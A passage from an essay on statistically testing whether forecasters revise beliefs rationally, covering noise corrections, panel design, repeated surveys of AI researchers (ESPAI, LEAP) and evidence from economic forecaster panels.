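| Simulated forecasters | Movement | Previous revision | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Give new evidence too little weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
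| Give new evidence too much weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Give their earlier opinion too little weight | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Give their earlier opinion too much weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Start at 60% when they should start at 50% | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test performs best when people process evidence badly. It is nearly useless for detecting the last group, who process evidence correctly but started with the wrong number. Augenblick and Rabin think this may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than bad starting points. For AI surveys it is a serious limitation, since the usual complaint about AI researchers is that their starting point was too cautious. Only the average revision detects that well, and it is also the test that a single piece of news shared by all respondents can most easily distort.

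Opposite mistakes can also cancel out within a dataset. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A panel of AI researchers who overreacted to every minor product launch but underreacted to ChatGPT could show about the right amount of movement overall. Analyzing quiet and eventful periods separately would help, provided the analyst classifies them by the news and not by how far the forecasts moved.

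### Careless and rounded answers

All of these tests treat the number a person types as the credence they hold. But someone who means "about a third" may enter 30% one year and 35% the next. Suppose each answer equals the person's true credence plus a random error with variance s², and the errors in different rounds are unrelated. Each revision then includes the errors from two answers, which adds 2s² to its expected square. The expected fall in measured uncertainty stays the same, because the errors lower measured uncertainty by the same amount at the start and the end.

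If a researcher always thinks HLMI by 2047 is 30% likely, but their answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, each apparent revision adds an average of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 to their movement. Ten rounds contain nine revisions, so their average movement will be 0.18, almost as much as the 0.21 a rational person starting at 30% should expect over the whole life of the question.

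Errors also create false reversals. When an answer is too high by accident, the revision leading up to it is too large and the one after it is too small. If a person's answers are pure noise, independent across rounds with variance s², regressing each revision on the previous one gives a slope of −0.5. Successive revisions share an answer, so their covariance is −s², while the variance of each revision is 2s². An analyst who didn't know this might conclude that the panel overreacts to news and then backtracks.

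The regression on the earlier forecast has the same weakness. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the slope that a rational group will appear to have:

apparent slope = −s² / (variance of true credences + s²)

If true credences have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the slope is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2. Someone who answers ten points above the average will seem to come down by two points, even if nobody has changed their mind. Independent errors can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found in language models, because such errors push the slope down.

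Akke and colleagues also derive corrections that need three rounds. For the slope, they use the answer from *two* rounds ago, whose error doesn't appear in the latest revision:

corrected slope = Cov(r₃, p₁) / Cov(p₂, p₁)

To correct the measure of movement, they estimated the noise from the products of successive revisions, which should average −s² if people are rational. They tried both corrections on a simulated perfect Bayesian, after adding random error to its beliefs. The corrections changed the slope from −0.035 to 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

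The movement correction can remove too much. A person who really overreacts and then backtracks also makes successive revisions of opposite sign, so the formula will classify part of this behavior as noise.

Rounding has less predictable effects. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, reports that most answers to probability questions are multiples of 5 or 10, and that a substantial fraction are so coarse that they can only stand for a wide range. Someone who goes from 24% to 26% and back, but rounds to the nearest 10%, will report 20%, 30% and 20%, which raises their measured movement from 0.0008 to 0.02. But someone who goes from 26% to 34% will report 30% both times and seem not to have moved. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% changed the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction by between −1% and +5%, depending on how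 strong the evidence was. Rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by 9% in the one case they report.

Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, estimate that carelessness accounts for 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error, about as much as systematic bias. In the geopolitical forecasts, however, Augenblick and Rabin calculate that errors would need a standard deviation of 13 points at a credence of 50% to explain all the excess movement. They consider that implausible for simple misreporting by volunteers who update regularly. I'm less sure that it would be implausible for a researcher who spends half a minute a year on a question about 2047. The consistency of individual forecasters doesn't rule out carelessness, because careless people are probably careless all year.

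Noise should also distort the results more in a survey about HLMI than in most of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations. Their simulated forecasters soon approach certainty, which leaves little room for noise, whereas credences about HLMI may stay in the middle of the scale for decades.

The most direct remedy is to measure the noise by asking some people the same question twice within a week or two, when hardly any news has arrived. The average squared difference between the two answers estimates 2s², the amount that noise adds on average to each squared revision. If the yearly revisions in a panel have an average square of 0.015 and uncertainty falls by 0.010 a year, movement looks 50% too high. But if answers given a week apart have an average squared difference of 0.005 (a typical difference of about seven points), noise accounts for the whole excess.

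People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the noise look smaller than it is. Putting the question among different ones the second time reduces this risk. Changing its format is another option, but the new format may itself change the answer. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people answer two sets of forecasting questions in the first and fifth of seven surveys, with the formats reversed the second time. A difference between a person's two answers could then come from carelessness, the change of format or news in the meantime.

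Some of this noise is arguably irrational too. If a researcher's sincere estimate moves from 30% on Monday to 40% on Friday for no reason, it violates the martingale property, and subtracting the difference hides a real failure to update rationally. A retest after a short interval can't distinguish this kind of drift from a typing error. But both interfere with testing whether AI researchers could have foreseen their revisions.

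### How much precision a panel adds

A panel also measures the average change more precisely than separate samples of the same size. Let σ² be the variance of people's answers in each round, n the number of respondents per round, and ρ the correlation between one person's answers in the two rounds. With separate samples, the sampling errors of the two averages are independent and their variances add:

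variance of the estimated change = σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

In a panel, someone who is unusually optimistic in the first round will probably be so in the second, and most of that optimism cancels out when the analyst subtracts:

variance of the estimated change = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With ρ = 0.6, a panel of 100 people gives a variance of 0.8σ²/100 = 0.008σ². Separate samples need 250 people in each round to match that, or 500 in all. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 2.7 points for both designs.

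The same calculation applies to ESPAI, where 461 people answered the HLMI question in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. With ρ = 0.6, a panel of about 290 would have measured the change in their mean credence just as precisely. Replacing half the panel each round would lose much of this advantage, since only the people who stay contribute to the correlation. The variance would then be 2σ²(1 − 0.5ρ)/n, or 1.4σ²/n. Careless answers also weaken the correlation. If noise makes up a quarter of the variance in each round, a correlation of 0.8 between people's true opinions shrinks to 0.6 between their answers.

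ESPAI didn't really lack precision, however. A panel's more important contribution would have been to remove the composition effect and show who moved.

Neither formula includes the effect of common news, which a panel of any size receives only once per interval. More questions help if different news settles them. If the revisions on k questions all have a correlation of c with one another, they carry as much information about the average revision as this many unrelated questions:

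k / [1 + (k − 1)c]

With c = 0.3, 32 questions provide as much information as about 3.1 unrelated ones, and 300 provide only as much as 3.3. The equivalent number of unrelated questions can never exceed 1/c. Asking 300 questions about language models will therefore provide less evidence about respondents' rationality than asking a few dozen about language models, robotics, chip exports, drug discovery and regulation.

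In *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, Clements (1997) examined how to pool forecasts of different events, which gives a test more power when each event has only a few forecasts. The standard errors must then allow for news that affects several forecasts at once, so Augenblick and Rabin group their half a million geopolitical forecasts by event as well as by person.

### Designing a survey for these tests

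Questions should name a fixed calendar date and ask for a probability, such as "How likely is it that this will have happened by the end of 2030?" The movement test doesn't work on expected years alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that *any* sequence of expected values can be very likely for some rational person. A researcher whose expected year keeps jumping between 2040 and 2060 might be giving a tiny weight to dates thousands of years away. The test does work if respondents also report the variance of their forecast, because the expected sum of squared changes in the expected year equals the expected fall in that variance, but it is easier to ask for probabilities.

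The wording, response format and question order must stay the same between rounds. The two ESPAI formats gave HLMI dates 17 years apart in a single round, so even a minor change to the questionnaire could produce apparent revisions larger than the real ones.

Most questions should resolve within a year or two. The organizers can then add each outcome to its series as a final credence of 0% or 100%, which exposes people whose forecasts are consistent with one another but wrong. New questions can replace the settled ones, and each year brings outcomes that depend on fresh news. A few long-range questions, including HLMI by a fixed year, should run throughout. People who forecast next year's benchmark scores sensibly may still forecast 2047 badly, so good results on the short questions would be only indirect evidence about the long ones.

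Rounds should be fairly close together, perhaps three months apart. If a researcher's credence rises from 30% to 60% after a product launch and drops back to 35% by the end of the year, an annual survey will record only a five-point increase. Missing a round doesn't bias the movement test, because a rational person's credences are still a martingale when observed less often, but it hides reversals like this one.

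Asking more often makes response error a larger share of each measured revision, because every answer has its own error. Suppose a year's news moves credences with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives an average squared revision of 0.01. If the news arrives evenly, each quarter accounts for 0.0025. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 points in each answer add 0.005 to the average squared revision, however short the interval. That is half the size of the signal in an annual survey but twice its size in a quarterly one, so a quarterly survey needs a retest.

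A fresh sample should answer the same questions at the same time as the panel. People who joined in the first year will not represent the field five years later, and the panel's answers may also change because some members drop out or because repeated interviews affect how the rest think. If the panel and the fresh sample start with similar forecasts and then diverge, the organizers know that something other than news is affecting the answers. The fresh sample needs to be large because comparing different people is less precise than comparing the same people's answers over time. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a panel of 100 and a fresh sample of 100 would have to differ by more than 8 points before anyone could rule out chance.

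## AI experts asked more than once

In September 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had taken part in the 2016 ESPAI and asked them again when they expected HLMI. The team knew of no earlier study that had surveyed the same AI forecasters more than once. Of the 84 people who replied, 49 gave usable HLMI answers that the team could match with their answers from just over three years earlier.

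In a larger second part of the study, 289 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 gave forecasts for the first time. The study therefore includes both a panel and a repeated cross-section over the same three years, and the two suggest different changes in forecasts.

| | The 49, in 2016 | The 49, in 2019 | Full 2016 sample | New 2019 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2037 | 2042 | 2032 | 2034 |
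| 50% chance of HLMI | 2062 | 2076 | 2058 | 2060 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 2105 | 2134 | 2106 | 2107 |
| Chance of HLMI by 2050 | 31% | 18% | 38% | 34% |

The full 2016 sample has a 50% date of 2058 here, not ESPAI's usual 2061, because the team combined the answers differently. It took the median of the shape parameters and the median of the scale parameters of everyone's gamma curves, instead of averaging the curves.

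### Why the two comparisons disagree

Between 2016 and 2019, the 50% date moved later by fourteen years among people who answered in both years, but by only two years between samples of different people. Zhang and colleagues regard the two-year shift as a sign that opinion in the field was stable, but the two samples in that comparison answered different questions.

The 49 repeat respondents got the 2016 definition again, which covers every task. The new sample got a looser definition of "human-level" machine intelligence, under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines would meet the looser definition first. Researchers whose views hadn't changed since 2016 should therefore have given an earlier date for it, but the new sample gave a slightly later one.

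In 2016, the 49 gave dates four years later than those of the full sample they belonged to, and in 2019 their dates were sixteen years later than those of the new sample. If opinion had moved equally in both groups, the looser definition would roughly account for the extra twelve years. Some of that gap could be due to chance or to newcomers giving earlier dates. Measuring the effect properly would have required giving the two definitions to random halves of one sample.

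AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own surveys, because Zhang's team reworded many questions. The panel is an exception, because the people the team recontacted received the 2016 questions again. Markus Anderljung, a member of Zhang's team, pointed this out in a discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), and Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the 2022 survey, agreed that the panel's answers were comparable.

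The 49 make up only about one in seven of the 2016 respondents, so drop-out was severe. Of the people who replied in 2019, 14% had been undergraduates in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. In both surveys, researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI much sooner than those educated in North America, so their lower reply rate may be why the 49 started out with later dates than the full sample. However, in a regression on all the demographic variables together, none was significantly associated with replying. Drop-out can't have produced the move from 2062 to 2076, because the same people gave both sets of answers. But the surveys don't show whether or how the other 303 respondents changed their minds.

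### What the 49 changed

ESPAI has two question formats. Each person in the panel got the same format both times, and the paper's supplement reports the two groups separately.

| Format | | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a given chance (27 people, medians) | 10% | 17 years | 20 years |
| | 50% | 47 years | 40 years |
| | 90% | 97 years | 100 years |
| Chance within a given time (22 people, means) | 10 years | 9% | 5% |
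| | 20 years | 21% | 11% |
| | 40 years | 42% | 25% |

Most of the shift seems to come from the 22 people who gave probabilities. The median 50% date of the other 27 moved a little earlier, from about 2063 to about 2060.

The probability answers can also be used to compare mean credence in HLMI by a fixed year, which is the comparison the theory requires. "Within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by late 2059 in the second. Linear interpolation between the 2019 answers for 20 and 40 years gives about 23% for 2056. These 22 people's mean credence in HLMI by 2056 therefore fell by about 19 percentage points, a slightly larger shift than ESPAI's between 2022 and 2023, and in the opposite direction.

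To test the change, Zhang and colleagues first compared the group curves for all 49 people with the curves that would arise if the answers were shuffled at random between the two years. Shuffling produced a gap as large as the real one about one time in ten, so they call the shift statistically insignificant, which they attribute to the small sample. They then ran a signed-rank test, which looks at the direction and relative size of each person's changes, on each format. The p-value was 0.86 for people who gave years and 0.026 for those who gave probabilities. The second result would count as significant on its own, but it just misses the 0.025 threshold under a standard correction for two tests.

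If anything, the signed-rank test understates the change in the second group. It compares each person's 2016 and 2019 answers for "within 40 years", but the 40 years ended three years later in the 2019 survey, so someone whose view hadn't changed should have given a higher figure the second time.

Three years without HLMI should have done almost nothing to make the 22 more cautious, since the combined 2016 curve for the 49 gave it less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2025. Repeating old answers wouldn't explain much of the change either. If all 22 had given the same probabilities again, their mean credence for 2056 would have fallen by only three or four points. The milestones AI reached in the meantime don't suggest a reason for pessimism. An AI system beat top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the date by which the 2016 respondents had given this an even chance.

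One extreme answer can greatly distort the average of the years people gave. Among the 27 respondents, the mean wait for a 90% chance of HLMI fell from 11,315 years in 2016 to 625 in 2019. One person who answered 300,000 years in 2016 and a far smaller number in 2019 would be enough to cause this drop.

### Individuals in the supplement

The supplement shows how a few unnamed individuals changed their forecasts, because some of the narrower milestones had only one matched respondent in a given format. In 2016, one researcher thought AI would take 200 years to have an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. In 2019, the same researcher answered five years, which turned out to be much closer. Another gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* best-seller within 50 years, and three years later changed this to 70.

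In 2016, the person who gave the Putnam answer put the 10% point a century away, so their credence in success by 2029 was at most 10%. By late 2019 it was 90%. Under the rule about large increases, a rational person at 10% should think there is at most a one-in-nine chance of ever reaching 90%. The jump isn't proof of irrationality, particularly as it is the most striking of 58 matched answers in that format. A typing error or a different reading of the question would also explain it.

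The results for the panel and the separate samples also differ on these milestones. Between samples of different people, the 50% date moved earlier for 13 of 18 tasks and later for five. Among people who answered twice, it moved earlier for eight and later for ten. No task had more than ten matched respondents, so the individual dates are weak evidence. The wording had also changed. In 2016 the question was when a task would be *feasible*, and in 2019 it was when someone would have achieved it and made it public. This change should push dates later, so the moves toward earlier dates in the new sample are stronger evidence than the moves toward later dates in the panel. Anderljung's remark about identical questions also covered the milestones, but the panel's time horizons for these had changed from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10.

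The question about HLMI's long-run effects had the most matched answers, from 68 people. Zhang and colleagues scored the five outcomes from −2 (extremely bad) to +2 (extremely good) and weighted the scores by the probabilities each person gave. The average score was 0.478 in 2016 and 0.472 in 2019. With a standard error of 0.09, this rules out an average shift of more than about a fifth of a point, but some people may have become much more hopeful and others much more worried.

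### What one revision per person can test

With two answers from each person, an analyst can calculate the average revision and see whether a few people or many account for it. The analyst needs a third answer to tell a real change of mind from a slip. If someone's credence goes from 40% to 20%, a third answer near 20% suggests that they meant the change. A return to 40% would suggest either that the 20% was careless or that they changed their mind back, and the analyst would need more answers to tell which.

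The 49 people who answered twice can't show whether their revisions were foreseeable either, because they all saw the same three years of news. Their answers do help interpret ESPAI's small shift between 2016 and 2022, since turnover could have hidden a move toward later dates by the respondents who stayed. The 49 did move later over the first half of that period. This is weak evidence against the idea that the same researchers had been gradually moving toward earlier dates since 2016, in a trend anyone could have extrapolated.

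### A larger panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a far more ambitious attempt, called LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run a new survey roughly every month for at least three years. Each survey, or "wave", has five or six questions.

The institute recruited experts from four fields: highly cited computer scientists and authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study AI or are prominent in their profession, employees of AI companies, and staff at organizations that work on AI policy. Its lists held 4,013 names. 339 experts, some of whom other invitees had recommended, completed at least one of the first three waves. "Superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the American public also answer the same questions.

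| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the first three waves | 339 | 60 | 1,400 |
| Basic pay per survey | $167 | $83 | $8 |
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |

Besides this pay, participants can win prizes for accuracy. Murphy and colleagues calculate the prizes with scoring rules that reward people for stating their real beliefs. Someone who spends 44 minutes on half a dozen questions, with prizes at stake, probably gives fewer careless answers than an ESPAI respondent who rushes through a page about HLMI.

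The experts who joined the panel differ from those the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for these differences by giving underrepresented people more weight. This did not change the typical forecast and moved the most affected one by 0.38 standard deviations. Weighting the initial panel cannot correct for any tendency of people to leave as their views change.

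Figures on how many experts have left are incomplete. Murphy and colleagues report that the number finishing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by a further 4% to the third. The 23% looks too high, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) report counts 277 experts and no more than 339 can have completed the first wave, so the drop can't have exceeded 18%. Either way, a big early loss followed by a small one is encouraging for a panel, because it suggests that the people who were going to lose interest did so right away.

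### The first repeated question

The institute had planned to start repeating questions in the second year, but it repeated the first one slightly sooner, in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question asks how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 covers changes comparable to the rise of humans.

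Respondents divide 100% among the levels, and averaging the levels with those probabilities as weights gives each person's expected level. This is a good quantity to follow because it is a mean and the target year stays fixed at 2040, so a rational person shouldn't expect their own figure to go up.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both survey waves. At most 399 people in these groups could have answered the first wave, so at least 66% of those who did answered again about nine months later.

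| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among participants who answered both times, about 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. Two separate samples might have produced the same averages without showing these individual changes. If the institute had then published medians, readers might well have seen experts at about level 8 both times and concluded that little had happened.

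If 26% of people moved by more than one level, the average squared revision was above 0.26. A rise of 0.20 shared by everybody would contribute only 0.04 to that. Most of the movement therefore came from changes that differed from person to person, for reasons the averages don't show.

The large moves also nearly cancel out. If the percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people rose and 29 fell by more than a level. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Even if the large moves averaged one and a half levels in each direction, they would raise the overall mean by only 0.06, so most of the experts' increase must have come from small upward moves by people in the 74%.

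The increase itself is probably not due to chance. If the revisions followed a bell curve, the published shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The matched group contains at least 204 experts, assuming there are still no more than 60 superforecasters, so the experts' average revision has a standard error of about 0.06. The increase of 0.20 is more than three times that.

The published figures don't show how much of the individual movement was carelessness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that asking a consistent panel repeatedly may help to distinguish genuine updating from noise. Two answers per person are too few to do this. A person who spreads 100% over several levels in July and again in April could easily arrive at a different average without reconsidering anything, and some of the people whose averages rose or fell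 by more than a level may have done so. Slightly more rose than fell, which is consistent with a modest common increase mixed with plenty of noise, but also with real disagreement about the year's events.

The institute also reports which level each person favored most. Among the matched experts, the share who favored "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters at first most often favored "technology of the decade" (38%), but by spring 2026 they most often favored "technology of the century" (43%). Based on the experts' two percentages alone, anywhere from 15% to 53% of the group could have switched to "century," the same range that two separate samples would give. The institute has both of each person's answers, so it could count how many switched.

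### Why nine months are not enough

Superforecasters began below the experts and moved up twice as far, which cut the gap from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. People with different priors should converge like this if they see the same informative news. The gap between the experts and the public grew slightly, perhaps because the public followed AI less closely or gave the news less weight.

Because the respondents all see the same news, nine months provide only one interval, however many people answer. All three groups moved up, as rational panelists would after a year of impressive progress. Showing that such increases were predictable would take many more intervals.

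Another question in Wave 8 shows how quickly common news can arrive. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Panelists who had answered in April would probably have raised their forecasts at once if the institute had let them. Whether they should have given higher forecasts in April depends on what they could have known then about unreleased models.

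Drop-out affects this interval too. If a third of the experts had left after the first wave and none of them had changed their opinion, the average increase among the original experts would have been about 0.13 levels instead of 0.20. Those who left could also have moved further than those who stayed.

Wave 9 moved on to catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Each new topic makes the panel more useful to policymakers, but only repeated questions can show how experts revise their answers.

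### When the panel is its own judge

The institute will settle some of LEAP's questions by asking the panel, because nobody can look up whether AI progress was "rapid". In the first wave, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each one as the best match. The experts' average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%.

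Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

The same belief can produce very different answers, depending on what the expert takes the question to mean. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, they expect 70% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, they expect 5% to say so anyway. If the expert gives their own probability of rapid progress, they answer 30%. If they give their average prediction for the panel's share, they answer 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 5% = 24.5%. If they give their median prediction, they answer 5%, because they consider that share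 more likely.

This matters for a study of revisions because a small change in credence can produce a large change in the answer. Bouchard's other example is a question about what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree, whatever the answer is. A person who thinks an eruption 49% likely, and who answers with the most likely share, will say 0%. If news then moves them to 51%, they will say 100%, which is the largest revision possible, although their credence has changed by only two percentage points.

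Connacher Murphy, the lead author of the LEAP report, replied to Bouchard that judging outcomes by the panel's later opinion lets the Forecasting Research Institute reward accuracy on questions that can't be judged any other way. He defended presenting the answers as probabilities but agreed that the report should explain the method better and specify that the answers concern the *best-matching* scenario. By early December 2025, after further criticism from a writer known as titotal, the institute had changed the report's wording. Under the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute made the same correction in its project announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

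Bouchard also thought the slow scenario far too ambitious, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and AI systems that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. People who expect less progress have no scenario that fits their view, and the ambitious descriptions may pull everyone's answers upward. Murphy answered that "best match" covers slower outcomes, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. This problem matters less for tracking revisions than for judging the level of the forecasts, provided the descriptions stay the same and affect people equally each time.

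In a separate dispute over a later wave, Good Judgment, the company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary of their views on AI forecasting lacked the nuance of the full report. The complaint was about presentation and didn't involve panelists' changes of mind.

Some of the tests still work once the answers are labeled correctly. If panelists always report the share they expect on average, a rational panelist's average revision should still be zero. But the movement test needs to change, because a vote share may end up at 40%, where p(1 − p) is still 0.24 even though nobody is uncertain any more. The analyst would need to use the variance of each person's forecast instead of p(1 − p).

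In Wave 8 the institute asked a question that avoids this difficulty. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. Assuming it will happen, they also gave dates, with medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The event is yes-or-no, so the probabilities are suitable for testing conservation of expected evidence, but the median dates have the same defects as ESPAI's.

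Even here, panelists are forecasting what their colleagues will believe. A panelist might lower their answer because they learned that other panelists are stubborn, without changing their own mind about AI. The panel's membership will also have changed many times by 2100, if the panel still exists.

The bigger problem is that this method can't expose mistakes the whole panel shares. If experts underestimate AI today and still underestimate it in 2030, few of them will choose the rapid scenario, and those who predicted a low share will win the accuracy prizes. The complaint about AI researchers is that they have been too cautious as a group, and only questions resolved by an outside measure, such as METR's time horizons, can prove it.

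## What panels of economic forecasters and households found

LEAP has repeated only one question so far, and it won't be settled until 2040. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, began in 1968 and mostly covers figures that come out within about a year. Each quarter, about 40 people predict inflation, output, unemployment and other figures for the current quarter and the next four. They are anonymous, but each has an identification number, so researchers can follow one person's successive forecasts of the same event. The median member stays for about 16 quarters, according to *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020).

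Because the outcomes are known, economists can test whether forecasters' errors were predictable. The error is the outcome minus the forecast. If a forecaster is rational, nothing they knew when answering should predict the error, including how much they had just revised their forecast. This test gives very different results for individual forecasts than for their average.

### A sluggish average of rational people

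Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested whether revisions of the *average* forecast predict its later errors:

later error = α + β × latest revision

For inflation, β was 1.2. When the average forecast rose by half a point, inflation typically came out 0.6 points above the new forecast. Across 13 variables, β averaged about 0.7 and was significantly positive for eight.

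When forecasters have private information, their average forecast can move predictably in the right direction but not far enough, even if each forecaster is perfectly rational. This pattern therefore doesn't establish that individual forecasters update too little. A small example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose inflation will be either 1% or 3%, with equal probability, and everyone forecasts 2%. Each forecaster then receives a private signal that is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. A signal of 4% can occur only if inflation will be 3%, and a signal of 0% only if it will be 1%. A signal of 2% is equally likely in both cases, so a forecaster who gets it should stay at 2%.

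| | Inflation will be | Signal | New forecast | Revision | Later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3% | 4% | 3% | +1 | 0 |
| Individual | 3% | 2% | 2% | 0 | +1 |
| Individual | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0 | −1 |
| Individual | 1% | 0% | 1% | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 3% | 3% | 2.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An individual's revision doesn't help predict their error. People who revised their forecast by a point are exactly right, and people who didn't revise are equally likely to be too high or too low. But the average forecast's error always equals its revision, so β, the slope from regressing errors on revisions, is 1 for the average and 0 for each individual.

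The general case takes only a few lines. Let x be the outcome and G the weight that each person gives to their new signal, so that

new forecast = (1 − G) × old forecast + G × signal

In a large group the private errors cancel, and the average signal equals x. For the average forecast, this gives

revision = G × (x − old forecast)

later error = (1 − G) × (x − old forecast)

and dividing the second line by the first,

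β = (1 − G) / G

In the example, G is 0.5 and β is 1. Coibion and Gorodnichenko's slope of 1.2 implies that G is about 0.45, so the average forecast moves a little less than halfway to the truth each quarter.

An individual's signal also contains an error, η, which makes their revision too large and pushes the later error the other way:

revision = G × (x − old forecast + η)

later error = (1 − G) × (x − old forecast) − G × η

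If V is the variance of x − old forecast and N is the variance of η, the covariance between revisions and forecast errors is G × [(1 − G)V − GN]. It is zero when G equals the Bayesian weight, V / (V + N). If people gave new information more weight than this, their errors would tend to be in the opposite direction from their revisions, and if they gave it less, in the same direction.

*Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) points out that Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression doesn't test rationality, because forecasters don't know the average revision when they answer. The regression does provide evidence that forecasters have different information, or notice different things. Their revisions also suggest this, since in 78% of quarters fewer than four fifths of forecasters moved their inflation forecasts in the same direction.

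The formula needs a correction when forecasters share some of the error. If the latest official figure is misleadingly high, everyone revises upward too far and the average forecast ends up too high. This pulls β below (1 − G)/G and makes forecasters seem better informed than they are. Gemmi and Valchev avoid the problem by comparing forecasters with one another. A forecaster who started a point below the average and then revised upward by half a point more than the average did has a G of 0.5, regardless of the shared news. Their estimates of G average about 0.5 across the variables they study, whereas the original regression implies 0.75. But careless answers would make their estimate too high, because a forecaster who mistakenly typed too low a number last quarter will appear to catch up with the average.

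### Individuals who move too far

The average forecast would also be sluggish if every forecaster were slow to react. Bordalo and colleagues therefore ran the same regression on individual forecasters, using 22 series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of major financial institutions that names its participants. The slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series for the average forecast, but negative in 14 for individuals.

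The table gives eight of the series, all from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The last column comes from separate regressions for each forecaster.

| Forecast | Slope, average | Slope, individuals pooled | Slope, median individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 | −0.20 |
| Real GDP | 0.44 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
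| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 | −0.44 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.24 |

A slope of −0.22 for nominal GDP means that a forecaster who raised their forecast by one point should, on average, have raised it by 0.78. Bordalo and colleagues conclude that individuals usually overreact, although they clearly underreact on unemployment and short-term interest rates. The 22 series are not independent tests, because several interest rates move together and four variables appear in both surveys.

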